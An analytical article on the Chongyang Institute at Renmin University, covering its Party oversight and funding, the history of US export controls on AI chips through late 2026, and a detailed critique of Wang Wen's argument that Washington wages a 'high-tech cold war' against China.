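# The Chongyang Institute's critique of US AI hegemony and chip controls

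## The institute and the American policies it criticises

The Chongyang Institute for Financial Studies (人大重阳, or RDCY) is a think tank at Renmin University of China in Beijing. Despite its name, much of what its staff publish concerns relations between the great powers, including American policy on artificial intelligence. Several of them, most prominently the institute's head, Wang Wen, argue that American talk of an AI race and limits on chip sales serve to preserve US dominance and hold China back. The limits are mostly export controls, which are government rules that forbid the sale of certain goods or technology abroad or require a licence for it. The US government began applying them to the chips used for modern AI in October 2022 and has changed them every year since.

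### A university think tank

Renmin University opened the institute on 19 January 2013 with 200 million yuan, then about $32 million, from Qiu Guogen, a graduate of the university who founded Chongyang Investment, a private fund in Shanghai. The Asia-Europe Foundation lists the institute as a joint creation of the university and the firm. Renmin University of China's *Chongyang Institute Receives Donation to Establish Global Governance Research Centre* (2017), a news item about a later gift, gives the size of Qiu's donation. The later gift came from a company named Jufeng Gold Control and paid for a new centre, with He Yafei, a former deputy foreign minister, as its first director.

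In a short note under its online articles, the institute describes itself as a "new type of think tank with Chinese characteristics" and says it has seven departments, four centres, and dozens of former politicians, bankers and scholars from around the world as senior fellows. The note appears, for example, under Shen and Dong (2026), *前沿大模型差距仅2.7%!中美AI竞争已并跑*, an article on how close Chinese and American models have come.

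That phrase is an official term. The Communist Party's Central Committee adopted it in November 2013, and in January 2015 the Party leadership and the State Council, China's cabinet, issued guidelines for such think tanks. The guidelines define them as non-profit institutions that study strategy and public policy to serve decision-making by the Party and the government, and place them under Party management. Universities, companies and private groups can run them. The definition does not include independence from the state, which an American or European reader may expect of a think tank.

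The label is also broad. The authorities give a narrower title, "national high-end think tank", to a short list of institutions. At Renmin, that title belongs to a different body, the National Academy of Development and Strategy. The academy also receives the money described in *国家高端智库研究基金项目执行报告* (2026), the Renmin University Education Foundation's report to the donor of the university's high-end think tank fund.

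Renmin is a public university, and Chinese law puts public universities under the leadership of their Party committees. Units that receive private money remain under that leadership. The university's Gaoling School of Artificial Intelligence, for example, draws on a pledge of 300 million yuan from the investor Zhang Lei. In the foundation's *高瓴高礼教育发展基金项目执行报告* (2026), another report to a donor, the school describes itself as working under the Party committee's "full leadership".

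RDCY's money takes a similar route, because the Chongyang donation sits in a fund inside the university's education foundation. The foundation's annual report, *2024年度工作报告* (2026), lists the university's Party secretary, Zhang Donggang, as chair of the board and Qiu Guogen as one of five vice-chairs. Twelve of the twenty board members, including Qiu, belong to the Party. In December 2024 the board voted 17 to 0 to approve the Chongyang fund's request to withdraw money it had invested. In 2017 the university's executive vice-president, Wang Liming, chaired RDCY's own board.

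The institute's research agenda also reflects official priorities. Renmin University of China credits the institute with work on "building a leading financial power", a slogan the leadership launched at a national finance conference in 2023. In September 2026, RDCY (人大重阳) reposted a university call for joint projects with foreign scholars (*专项申报启动!人大全球文明交流互鉴合作研究计划*). The call opens with Xi Jinping Thought and requires each project's central question to match a guide to approved topics.

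The Party has authority over the university, and the university's Party secretary chairs the board that handles the Chongyang money. An RDCY article attacking Beijing's own technology policy would therefore be surprising, and an author's agreement with the government is weak evidence of independent judgement. But these records show only oversight and general direction, not that an official or Qiu dictated a particular text, and the institute has no power to speak for the government. It is sensible to credit an argument to whoever signed it, and to the institute only where it published the text as its own.

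### Wang Wen and the institute's outlets

Wang Wen came to the institute from journalism. According to *Wang Wen*, a short biography from the Global Solutions Initiative, he was chief op-ed editor and an editorial writer at the *Global Times*, a newspaper under the Party's *People's Daily*, and won a China News Award in 2011. The biography also lists him as secretary-general of the Green Finance Committee of the China Society for Finance and Banking and as a researcher at a centre under the State Council's Counsellors' Office.

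Wang Wen's title at RDCY has changed over the years. The university called him executive director in 2017, and he signed himself executive dean in Wang (2024), *Global Technology Competition Enters the "High-Tech Cold War Era"*, in which he accuses the United States of waging such a war. By April 2026 he was dean (院长) of both the institute and the university's School of Global Leadership, according to the institute's *下一个十年* (2026), an announcement of a public dialogue. Another biography, *Dr Wang Wen*, written for a conference, describes him as an adviser to several Chinese ministries and credits many of his reports with an effect on policy. His posts certainly give him a route to officials, but it is harder to know how much they listen, since the evidence of his influence is one line in that biography.

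The institute's writers address both Chinese and foreign readers. Wang's 2024 paper appeared in the *Bulletin of the Chinese Academy of Sciences*, a journal whose youth editorial committee he helps to run. Shen and Dong's article, written in English, appeared in the state newspaper *China Daily* on 18 August 2026. The institute then posted it in English and Chinese on its account at NetEase, a Chinese web portal. That account had about 12,500 posts and 40,000 followers at the end of August. The institute also runs reader groups on the messaging service WeChat. Some pieces appear abroad, such as Wang's guest essay for the *New York Times* in August 2022. Foreign speakers also come to Beijing. The April 2026 dialogue paired Wang with Sarwar Kashmeri, who hosts an American current-affairs programme, with interpretation between Chinese and English.

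### Why large AI models need advanced chips

A large AI model is a list of numbers, often hundreds of billions of them. Training runs text through the model and adjusts those numbers to correct its errors, and nearly all of the work is multiplication and addition on large grids of numbers. An ordinary processor does a few of these calculations at a time, while Nvidia's GPUs and Huawei's Ascend chips do many thousands at once. Training runs for leading models passed 10^25 operations several years ago. One Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022, peaks at roughly 10^15 operations a second and in practice reaches perhaps 40 per cent of that, so a single chip would need about 800 years for a run of that size. Ten thousand would need about a month, but only if they could exchange results and fetch numbers from memory fast enough to stay busy. The links between chips and the high-bandwidth memory beside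 them therefore matter as well as raw speed. Older chips can do the same calculations, but the job takes more of them and more electricity. Serving a finished model to millions of users also takes many chips. This computing capacity is usually called compute.

### From the first chip rules to the AI Action Plan

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the first rules on 7 October 2022. They required a licence to sell China any chip above two thresholds, one for arithmetic speed and one for the speed of its links to other chips. BIS would refuse licences by default, according to the *Fortune* commentary *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls* (2026). Nvidia's A100 and H100 exceeded both thresholds. The rules also covered machinery for making advanced chips and required Americans to obtain a licence before helping Chinese plants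 produce them. The Biden administration described its approach as "small yard, high fence", meaning strict controls on a narrow set of technologies.

Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions for China with slower links between chips. On 17 October 2023 BIS dropped the link-speed test and added a measure of computing power relative to a chip's area, which brought both under the controls. It also extended the licence requirement to dozens of other countries to stop resale. Nvidia then designed the much weaker H20. BIS next extended the controls on 2 December 2024, adding high-bandwidth memory and more kinds of chipmaking equipment. It also put 140 more organisations on the Entity List, a register of foreign bodies that need a licence to receive American goods.

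On 9 August 2023 President Biden signed an order restricting American investment in Chinese semiconductors, quantum computing and AI. The Treasury's regulations implementing the order took effect on 2 January 2025. They forbid some deals and require investors to notify the Treasury of others.

In its last days in office, the administration went further with the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS released on 13 January 2025. King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips* (2025) outlines the rule, which would have sorted the whole world into tiers for chip licences and controlled the export of some model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. One aim stated in the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) was that "the world's AI runs on American rails".

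President Trump's officials announced in May 2025 that they would not enforce the rule. Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Reverses Course on AI Diffusion Rule* lists BIS's reasons, including the burden on industry and the irritation of partners placed in the second tier. BIS issued three guidance documents at the same time. In one, it warned that production of Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D chips had probably breached American controls, because American technology had gone into them, and that anyone using them without permission risked a penalty. The first announcement applied the warning to use "anywhere in the world", but BIS soon removed those words. The other two documents covered the training of models for Chinese military purposes and the signs that chips are being diverted to a forbidden buyer through a third party.

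The White House published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan* on 23 July 2025. The plan gives federal agencies instructions and recommendations but has no legal force of its own. Most of it deals with domestic policy, such as lighter regulation and quicker permits for data centres. The foreign policy section recommends selling complete packages of American AI to allies and countering Chinese influence in international bodies. It also recommends stricter enforcement of chip export controls, including checks on where exported chips are, and new controls on components of chipmaking machines.

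### Changes of course on Nvidia

The rules on what Nvidia may sell to China changed repeatedly. In April 2025 the government told the company that even the H20 needed a licence, which stopped sales. In July it reversed that decision, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 per cent of its revenue from those sales. In December 2025 President Trump said he would allow sales of the H200 to approved Chinese buyers, with 25 per cent of the revenue going to the government. The H200 has more than six times the H20's rated arithmetic speed. A BIS rule of January 2026 put the new policy into effect by replacing the presumption of refusal with case-by-case review, under extra security conditions.

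The US then approved the export of many chips, but few were delivered. *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (ABC News, 2026) reports a congressional committee's finding that BIS had cleared 879,868 chips for companies with Chinese ties by 11 May 2026. The figure covers Nvidia's H200 and a comparable chip from its competitor AMD. The two firms had sought approval for more than 3.4 million. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, a senior Commerce official, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had arrived (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*, 2026). Nvidia said in November that it had stopped shipping H200s to China.

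### The rules in December 2026

Sales of the most advanced American chips to China remain illegal. Sales of the H200 and its equivalents can be licensed case by case, and on 20 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that these older chips needed no further restriction. The investment rules also remain in force. The newest measure addresses Chinese companies' renting of time on American chips in other countries' data centres, a practice that earlier controls had largely left alone.

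BIS announced the remote-access rule in mid-November in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). It attributed the text to the Treasury and the National Security Council, although BIS is the agency that issues such rules. Days earlier, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned over ties to a former executive of Megaspeed, but he has since returned to the post. According to ABC News in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), Megaspeed is a Singapore company that rents compute to Chinese firms, and American investigators suspect it of diverting chips.

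The rule took effect on 19 November. The law firm Morrison Foerster explains how it works in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A seller needs a licence to send advanced AI chips anywhere in the world if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. An H100 rates a little under 16,000, so the threshold is roughly 760 of them. Sites that share their work across a network count as one data centre. The requirement also applies if an owner later switches existing chips to serving Chinese customers. Data centres that already provided this much compute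 to such companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence.

BIS sees a high risk of diversion in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, so the rule also now requires a licence to sell advanced AI chips to those countries, with an exemption for qualifying American companies there. It gives chip factories fewer ways to show that an advanced chip they make for an unapproved designer is not a controlled AI chip. It also formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule, which the government had stopped enforcing eighteen months earlier.

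BIS is taking comments on the new rule until 19 January 2027 and may still revise it. The rule governs shipments of hardware, but Congress may go further with the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the Commerce Department require licences for renting remote access to that hardware. The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, but the Senate has not passed it. Senators are also considering bills that would let Congress review chip licences and would press the Netherlands and Japan to match American limits on sales to Chinese chipmakers.

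## Wang Wen's argument that the United States is waging a "high-tech cold war"

Wang Wen set out his case in full in a 2024 paper for the *Bulletin of the Chinese Academy of Sciences*. The paper covers high technology in general, including AI, quantum computing, nuclear fusion and biotechnology. Wang argues that great powers rise by leading technological revolutions, and that Western governments therefore treat technology as a matter of national security. He says they subsidise their own industries and form alliances that shut China out. He sees their alarm as a sign of China's progress, and argues that China should respond by concentrating its resources on the technologies it lacks and sharing others with developing countries.

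The phrase "high-tech cold war" (高科技冷战) is a variation on an already common one. In 2018 Zhao Gang, a researcher at a Chinese institute for science policy, described a growing atmosphere of "technology cold war" in *寻找竞合状态下的最大公约数*, an essay on scientific relations with the United States. In 2019 the American political-risk consultancy Eurasia Group said in a note, *Checking in on Chinese tech*, that "the tech cold war is here to stay".

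Wang opens with President Biden's August 2023 order on investment in China, which he says deepened the "Cold War" character of American policy. For this he cites his first reference, an article from this earlier writing, Adam Segal's *The Coming Tech Cold War With China* (2020). The article appeared three years before the order, so it cannot support a claim about it. Segal, an American specialist in Chinese technology policy, also described both sides as active, with Beijing speeding up its work on semiconductors and mobilising its technology companies. Wang instead describes a cold war that Washington wages and China has to find a way out of.

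### From technological revolutions to national security

Wang begins with 500 years of history, in which Britain rose on the mechanisation of the eighteenth century and the United States on electrification and then computing. He says policymakers have learned that national power grows with innovation. He thinks a fourth revolution is now beginning, and he dates it using the theory of Kondratiev waves, in which economies go through booms and slumps of 50 to 60 years as new technologies spread. By his account, the internet wave began in the 1980s, peaked around 2000 and sank into depression after 2015. Whoever leads the next wave will probably hold the most profitable parts of the world economy, so falling behind now would be very costly. Companies seem to agree. Wang reports that industrial spending on research grew by about 4.6 per cent a year between 2013 and 2022, while the economy grew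 by 3.2 per cent.

Economists dispute whether Kondratiev waves exist, and Wang's own dates give the internet wave only about 40 years. His remarks on Nobel prizes raise a more serious problem. Some Chinese scholars worry that only one person has won a science Nobel for research done in China. Wang reassures them that before the 1940s the United States trailed far behind Europe in such prizes, even though it had been the largest industrial economy for decades. But if that is right, America became a great power largely by using inventions on a huge scale, and leading in discovery mattered less. The race to the frontier may then be less decisive than he assumes.

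The next step in Wang's argument requires only that governments believe in the race, and they plainly do. Wang points to recent security strategies from the United States, Japan, Germany and the European Union, all of which give technology a central place. He concludes that the West "equates hegemony maintenance with technological security", where hegemony means dominance that one state uses to set terms for others. The strategies do show that Western governments link technology to security, but Wang quotes nothing from them about hegemony and gives no other reason to think that security is a cover for it.

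The Chinese wording widens this gap. In the paper's Chinese abstract, "all major economies, including the United States" treat technology as a foundation of national security. The English abstract adds a sentence that attributes the same attitude to "Western countries, led by the United States". China is a major economy, so the Chinese version presumably applies to it too. Linking technology to security therefore cannot be the offence in itself, and Wang has to show that Western governments act on this belief in a way that China does not.

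### Subsidies at home and alliances abroad

The first of Wang's two kinds of evidence about Western conduct is funding. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 authorised about $280 billion, and chipmakers that take its subsidies must build in the United States. The European Commission planned to invest €100 billion in digital technology, and Japan increased its own funding. Wang calls the American law a high-subsidy act for a single industry, but by his own figures $200 billion of the total was for research more broadly. He also omits the clause that would best support his argument, which bars companies that accept the chip subsidies from expanding advanced chipmaking in China for ten years.

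The second part is exclusion. Wang lists the US-EU Trade and Technology Council, which he says was set up to counter "non-market economies", and the "Chip 4", a grouping of the United States, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan that he describes as a closed production loop. He adds Biden's limits on investment and "friend-shoring", Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen's term for moving supply chains to trusted countries. He thinks an internet declaration that Washington issued with 60 partners looks like the start of a technological NATO, and he counts American efforts to win over India and South-East Asia as part of the encirclement.

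Subsidies are weak evidence for Wang's thesis because most large economies, including China, pay them, and Wang wants China to spend more. Exclusion is a better test, yet his paper never names the export controls of October 2022, the most important American measure of the period. CSIS's *China's New Strategy for Waging the Microchip Tech War*, an analysis from a Washington think tank, describes those rules as narrow in many ways but also as a reversal of 25 years of policy. The United States had previously restricted shipments meant for a military use or a banned buyer, and now it restricted advanced AI chips for China as a whole. These controls would support the claim that Washington wants to hold back an entire country much better than a council that meets to discuss standards.

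Wang refers to the rules only by citing a newspaper. He writes that the *New York Times* called America's chip blockade tantamount to an act of war. His source is a July 2023 article by Alex W. Palmer, *'An Act of War': Inside America's Silicon Blockade Against China*. The headline quotes C.J. Muse, a semiconductor analyst at the investment firm Evercore ISI, who said that if someone had described the rules to him five years earlier, he "would've told you that's an act of war". Muse was explaining how far opinion had moved, and the newspaper did not call the rules an act of war in its own voice. The headline of the article's Chinese version is very close to Wang's sentence, but it also puts "act of war" in quotation marks.

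The mistake does little to weaken Wang's argument, because Palmer himself wrote that the rules "amounted to a declaration of economic war on China". Palmer's interviews also support Wang better than the phrase he chose. Gregory Allen of CSIS told Palmer that the United States meant to reverse China's current state of the art as well as stop its progress. Emily Kilcrease, a former American trade official, said that the technologies Washington had picked "happen to be the areas that will power future economic growth". Neither was speaking for the government, but both described a policy whose effects would reach well beyond the Chinese army, which is much of what Wang wants to prove.

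His claim that business encouraged the strategy is weaker. According to the English text of the paper, technology companies "from 64 countries" formed the Semiconductors in America Coalition in May 2021 to press the White House for chip subsidies. TechPowerUp's *Big Tech and Lobby* gives the coalition 64 members, including Apple, Intel, Samsung and TSMC, so the figure refers to companies, not countries. The error may come from the machine translation into English, because the character used to count companies in Chinese, 家, is also the second character of the word for "country" (国家). The coalition also lobbied Congress first, rather than the White House. Lazzaro (2021), a report for S&P Global, describes its letter asking House and Senate leaders to fund chip manufacturing and its support for Biden's $50 billion plan.

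The larger problem is with Wang's argument rather than the translation. He cites the coalition as proof that companies backed "small yard, high fence", which he describes as an attempt to comprehensively block technology exports to competitors, but the coalition was asking for factories in the United States. A chipmaker can want a US subsidy and still want to keep selling to China, as Nvidia's repeated redesigns of its chips for the Chinese market suggest.

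Zhao Minghao of Fudan University describes the American-led camp as less united than Wang does. His *地缘技术视角下的美国对华芯片遏压* (2023) also refers to American-led "chip alliances", but it lists disputes within the American chip industry, between the government and chip companies, and between Washington and its allies. The October 2022 rules support his account, since the United States issued them without Japan and the Netherlands. Palmer calls that decision a diplomatic gamble because both countries make machinery that China could have bought instead. They agreed to similar controls only in January 2023.

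### How far the Cold War comparison holds

Wang compares Western policy to the Cold War because he sees it as dividing the world into two camps and aiming to defeat an opponent. Export controls give the comparison some basis. From 1949 to 1994, the United States and its allies ran CoCom, a committee that restricted exports of strategic goods to the Soviet bloc, and American scholars now study it for lessons about China. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) concludes that such regimes tend to grow, and that growth weakens enforcement and tempts members to defect. CoCom also failed to keep key technologies from the Soviet Union. The comparison is defensible, but a system with weak enforcement and members tempted to defect fits poorly with the closed camp in Wang's paper.

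Trade is the most obvious difference. China was importing about $400 billion of chips a year when Palmer wrote, and had recently spent more on them than on oil. The Soviet Union never depended nearly as much on Western industry, nor did Western industry depend on Soviet customers.

Several Chinese writers reject or qualify the label. Huang Zhong, in *"冷战"视角下的中美"新冷战"* (2022), compares the present with the late 1940s and finds no two-bloc structure and little of the power vacuum that the United States and the Soviet Union fought to fill. He thinks the conflicts of interest between China and the United States can be reconciled. He uses the term "cold-war-like" (类冷战) instead, though he blames American Cold War thinking for the hostile tone. Zhang Jiadong, in the *Global Times* article *警惕科技新冷战,遏华注定徒劳*, treats "new cold war" as a story that American politicians and media promote to split the world's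 technology system. He thinks China should refuse the term, which Wang adopts. Researchers at the Chinese think tank Anbound accept "technology cold war", but in Eurasia Review's *The Asymmetrical US-China 'Technology Cold War'* they describe an uneven one in which the United States has a significant advantage.

Wang Wen's underlying accusation is widely shared. Cai Cuihong and Wang Biye (2025), in *Strategy of U.S. Tech-war Toward China*, also argue that Washington fears the decline of its hegemony and is fighting a "tech-war" to sustain it. One can agree with them about American motives and still think "cold war" is the wrong name for a rivalry between two such large trading partners.

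### American alarm as evidence of Chinese progress

Wang then turns to Chinese readers who feel discouraged. He writes that the sense of crisis in the United States has risen sharply, and that the joint Western effort to contain China "itself demonstrates" the country's real progress. The argument has some merit. Governments rarely build coalitions to slow a country that poses no challenge. If China had made no progress, Washington would also have had less reason to impose controls that cost American companies a good deal of money.

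But the inference is weak. Washington also bans the sale of advanced chips to Iran and North Korea, and nobody takes this as a sign that they are strong in AI. Alarm can also be mistaken. In the late 1950s, American politicians warned that the Soviet Union was ahead in missiles when it was not. To show that China is advancing, Wang needs evidence that does not depend on American reactions.

Wang has some evidence that China has made broad progress in science and technology. China publishes the most papers in the natural sciences, files the most patent applications and in 2022 took first place in the Nature Index, which counts papers in leading journals. That year the World Intellectual Property Organization placed 21 of the world's top 100 science and technology clusters in China, which drew level with the United States for the first time. Wang also cites a 2021 Harvard report that predicted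 China would approach or overtake the United States in several fields within ten years. Most of this evidence measures quantity, however, and little of it concerns advanced chips and the machines that make them, where American pressure was greatest.

Wang concedes that some of China's core technologies still lag behind America's, that bottlenecks remain, and that top talent is scarce. He writes that too many Chinese inventions never leave laboratories and patent books. He describes the United States as still a "pathfinder", while China is moving from "follower" to "parallel runner".

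One of Wang's sources supports him less than he suggests. He attributes to Eurasia Group a passage saying that decoupling, the separation of the two economies, will not weaken China's technology sector and will slow China only by harming American companies. The passage comes from *US-China tech "Cold War" is on*, an article by GZERO Media, a news outlet that Eurasia Group owns. Only the clause about slowing China at American companies' expense comes from a Eurasia Group analyst, Xiaomeng Lu. The article says that decoupling "won't cripple" Chinese technology, which is a milder claim than saying it won't weaken the sector. Wang does not quote the article's opening, which calls the "Cold War" framing a fallacy with a kernel of truth in the technology sector, or its statement that China's rise is partly due to subsidies and the exclusion of Western rivals.

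A harder problem is that Wang never says what evidence would count against his thesis, and it is unclear whether anything Washington does could. He takes new restrictions as evidence both of containment and of China's success, and friendly approaches to India as evidence of encirclement. If the United States relaxed a control, a defender of the thesis could say that the blockade had failed, or that Washington wanted to keep China dependent on American chips.

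Washington relaxed its rule on H200 chip sales to China in January 2026. That August, the Chinese news site Guancha introduced its interview with Cai Cuihong, *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026), by writing that American pressure had "only intensified" since the first Trump administration and that alarm in Washington over Chinese AI models was close to panic. The claim of growing pressure had some support, because very few of the approved chips had reached China and officials were reportedly considering a ban on Chinese models. But an account of steadily rising pressure should also explain why Washington approved the sales.

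Wang's thesis could be tested by looking at what the controls cover and how they change over time. If Washington wants to stop a rival's growth, its controls should reach civilian industries with little military use and should tighten as China catches up. A government worried mainly about weapons would leave most civilian trade alone and might loosen the rules once a chip was no longer near the frontier. Wang does not sort his evidence this way, and he tends to treat any measure that disadvantages China as part of one plan.

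### China's four-part answer

Wang's four-part programme calls for China to "break through" the current position, "reconstruct" a new one, "lead" the changes under way and "revitalise" the whole. The Chinese name of each part contains 局, a word for a situation that is also used for a game of chess.

The first part of Wang's plan is to break through by concentrating state resources on core AI algorithms, photoelectric chips (which use light as well as electricity) and lithography machines (which print circuits onto silicon). Wang calls the ability to concentrate resources a long-standing advantage of the Chinese system. He also wants steady public spending, recruitment of foreign talent and a leading role for companies. The second part would move inventions out of the laboratory through better licensing, evaluation and profit-sharing. In the third, China would work through the Belt and Road,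 its programme of overseas investment and infrastructure, and share more high technology with developing countries to "hedge against Western suppression". The last part covers digital government and model cities that would impress other nations.

The machine translation of the third part has China "collecting technological intelligence in real-time", which sounds like spying in English. The usual Chinese term, 科技情报, also covers gathering published scientific information, so the English wording is not evidence that Wang recommends espionage.

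Concentrated state funding has a mixed record in chips. Palmer reported in 2023 that at least six multibillion-dollar Chinese chip projects had failed in the previous several years, and that tens of thousands of companies had entered the industry, some with little expertise and seeking easy government funds. Lithography machines are especially hard to develop. ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced ones, began working on them in 1997 and took more than 20 years to bring them to market. But Palmer also noted that the controls gave Chinese chipmakers customers who had previously preferred foreign suppliers.

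Wang objects to Western governments treating technology as an instrument of national power, yet he asks his own government to strengthen its scientific forces for national security and to forge "trump card" technologies. This looks inconsistent, but he can reasonably reply that building up one's own industry differs from stopping someone else's, just as training harder for a race differs from tripping a rival. On this reading, his real objection is to denying other countries technology, and China can pursue self-reliance without hypocrisy.

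The reply works only if China does not impose such restrictions itself. In July 2023, a month before the order that opens Wang's paper, Beijing announced that exporters would need licences to sell gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips. Wang does not mention this. He could defend it as retaliation by the weaker party, but if he accepts restrictions imposed for a good enough reason, he has to explain why American security concerns can never be one.

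His programme also offers little to the countries that the United States most needs for its controls. In *U.S. Technology Competition with China and China's Countermeasures*, two Chinese economists start from a similar view of American policy but expect tensions among allies, business interests and party politics to hamper it. They advise Beijing to improve relations with America's allies, expand ties with developing countries and stay open to talks with Washington. Wang writes of finding gaps in a "Western encirclement" and looks for partners mainly in the developing world, even though the advanced lithography machines he wants China to master come from the Netherlands, a US ally.

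## How the institute presents the AI race to Chinese and foreign readers

Wang Wen wrote his 2024 paper on the "high-tech cold war" for a Chinese scientific journal, but he and his colleagues also address foreigners in English, and their tone varies a good deal. A speech to a Polish host in December 2024, probably by Wang, attacks American "high-tech hegemony" as a threat to global security. In a *China Daily* article of August 2026, two of the institute's researchers ask China and the United States to cooperate on AI.

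### A speech without a named speaker

Tencent News carried the speech without naming the speaker, who thanks a Professor Nowiak for the invitation and mentions Poland's future. The speaker was probably addressing a Poznań conference on AI. The programme, Adam Mickiewicz University's *Beyond Europe. Artificial Intelligence in International Relations and Communication* (2024), names Wojciech Nowiak as moderator of the 13 December panel "China – The Technological Leader of the Global South", but lists no speakers for it. Serbia's Institute of International Politics and Economics, one of whose researchers took part, describes the panel as an online event.

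Wang is the obvious candidate for the speaker, because he gave a similar warning at a conference in Guangzhou earlier that month. According to *We may witness tech hegemony in the era of AI* (Lai, 2024), he said that algorithms had left a few multinational companies in control of the flow of information and the shaping of ideas worldwide. But the similarity does not prove that the speech was his, so it is safer to leave the speaker unnamed and to treat the speech as the institute's message only where Wang or a colleague has signed something similar.

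The speaker argues that a handful of technology companies now have more power than most countries and use algorithms to steer what people think and how they vote. He or she says the American government works with these companies and, with more than 600 military bases, monitors the whole world. In the speaker's view, Europe and Japan have become weak, and other countries must rely on the United States. The speaker claims that only China has escaped this dependence in the past decade, and that Washington wants to contain it because it sells its technology cheaply. The speaker ends by warning that the world will become more dangerous if a few companies control AI and AI then controls the world.

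To show how powerful the companies are, the speaker says that the world's top 20 economies include eight countries and nine high-tech companies: Microsoft, Apple, Nvidia, Google, Amazon, Tesla, TSMC, Broadcom and Samsung. That leaves three places unaccounted for. The speaker does not say what the ranking measures, but the companies could only come near the top by market value, the price of all their shares. Economists usually rank countries by gross domestic product, the value of what they produce in a year. Market value depends on the profits investors expect over many years, so comparing it with GDP is like comparing the price of one person's house with another person's salary. Apple was worth more than $3.5 trillion in December 2024, but its sales in its last financial year were about $390 billion.

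The ranking is wrong even if one accepts the comparison. Samsung was worth roughly $250 billion at the time, and dozens of countries, including Poland, produce more than that in a year. The claim that other countries and regions generally have no high-tech companies is also doubtful, since Samsung is South Korean and TSMC is Taiwanese.

A 2026 article by Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, has a better figure for the speaker's underlying worry. She writes that Amazon, Microsoft and Google took 63 per cent of the world's spending on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2025. *Cai Cuihong on the Nature & Harms of America's Digital Hegemony*, from Tracking People's Daily, the newsletter that translated her article, objects that she makes no real distinction between the interests of American companies and those of the American state, citing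 recent friction between Washington and both Nvidia and Anthropic. The same objection applies to the Polish speech, because Nvidia's redesigned chips for the Chinese market are hard to explain if the company and the government form a single system of control.

### Cheap technology as the cause of containment

The speaker cites three industries as evidence that China offers the world a fairer deal. China has 60 per cent of the world's 5G base stations, at 40 per cent of the price of those "dominated by the United States". Chinese brands make at least 70 per cent of new energy vehicles, at two-thirds of the American-dominated price. China also has over 80 per cent of the solar market, and panels cost a tenth of what they did 20 years ago. The speaker predicts that chips will become cheaper too.

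The 5G comparison has the wrong rival, since the main Western makers of 5G equipment are Sweden's Ericsson and Finland's Nokia. But cheap Chinese solar panels and electric cars have helped buyers in poorer countries. They have also provoked Washington, and in September 2024 the Biden administration raised tariffs on Chinese electric cars to 100 per cent and on solar cells to 50 per cent.

Tariffs keep out a competitor's cheap goods, whereas export controls stop the competitor from buying. The controls on AI chips also began in a field where, by the speaker's own account, Chinese prices had yet to fall. Washington may have wanted to keep chips from becoming as cheap as Chinese solar panels, but the price of solar panels shows only why it might have feared this, not that it wrote the chip rules for that reason.

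The speaker also says that China has never held back its technology, but in December 2023, a year before the speech, Beijing banned the export of technology for making rare-earth magnets. The final warning about a few companies controlling AI deserves to be taken seriously, but it would apply equally to Chinese companies. The speaker offers China's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative as the answer and says that Europe has similar ideas, but does not explain how the initiative would stop companies from gaining such control.

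### Wang Wen's interviews and speeches abroad

Wang has made much of this case under his own name, especially in Russia. Speaking at a Moscow economic forum in June 2025, he said that China's rise was breaking the West's monopoly on advanced technology. He called on Russian scholars, officials and companies to help shape a technological future outside Western control. China's rise, he told them, brought Russia opportunity rather than competitive pressure.

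Later that month he went further in an interview with the Russian newspaper *Vedomosti*. He expects the "high-tech new cold war" to produce two rival groups, a Western camp led by the United States and an emerging one of "China + Russia and other resource countries". He does not welcome this split, which he thinks will scatter research spending and leave the world with "parallel universes" of technology. But he advises Russia to adapt by taking in more Chinese technology and sending China more raw materials. This arrangement is much less equal than the "technological equality" described to the Polish audience. Cai complains that the United States confines developing countries to the less profitable parts of the digital economy, and a Russian reader might wonder whether supplying raw materials to China would be any better.

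In this interview, Wang was also franker about China's weaknesses than the speaker in the Polish text, who called China the only country to have escaped American control in high-tech innovation. When *Vedomosti* suggested that China increasingly preferred to carry out big projects alone, Wang answered that this overestimated what China could do by itself in many high-tech fields, "such as high-end chip manufacturing". If the speaker in the Polish text was also Wang, he changed his emphasis considerably in six months.

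The institute translates many of these appearances and posts them for Chinese readers, sometimes under headlines that are stronger than the text. In the Chinese version of the *Vedomosti* interview, Wang says that dealing with American hegemony remains the first foreign-policy task of "many" emerging economies (许多), but the institute's headline changes this to "most" (多数). The English version mistranslates Wang's word for the division of technology into blocs (区块化) as "blockchain", so in English, Russia must survive in a "'blockchain' high-tech divided world".

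The institute advertises foreign approval to Chinese readers. In December 2025 Wang gave a YouTube interview to Glenn Diesen, a Norwegian professor of international relations, about China's "de-Americanisation", which the institute presented as a response to American pressure rather than a plan of China's own. In its headline for the transcript on NetEase, *外网爆火对话“中国人已觉醒”,狂揽500条好评*, the institute boasts of 500 favourable comments. Much of its foreign outreach has little to do with chips. In October 2024 Wang spoke at a BRICS seminar at the University of São Paulo, and the institute headlined the talk with an assurance that China did not want to become a new hegemon. In *“Chinamaxxing”全球刷屏!该文揭秘西方为何开始“粉”中国*, Wang (2026) told American readers that the fashion for Chinese habits among young Westerners showed a change in whom they expect to lead.

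In April 2024 the English home page of the Chongyang Institute for Financial Studies listed a piece by one of its foreign fellows, the British economist John Ross, who accused the United States of smearing Chinese industry as it lost its own competitive edge. The page also listed articles by Wang for the BBC, the US-based magazine *The Diplomat* and Russia's Valdai Club.

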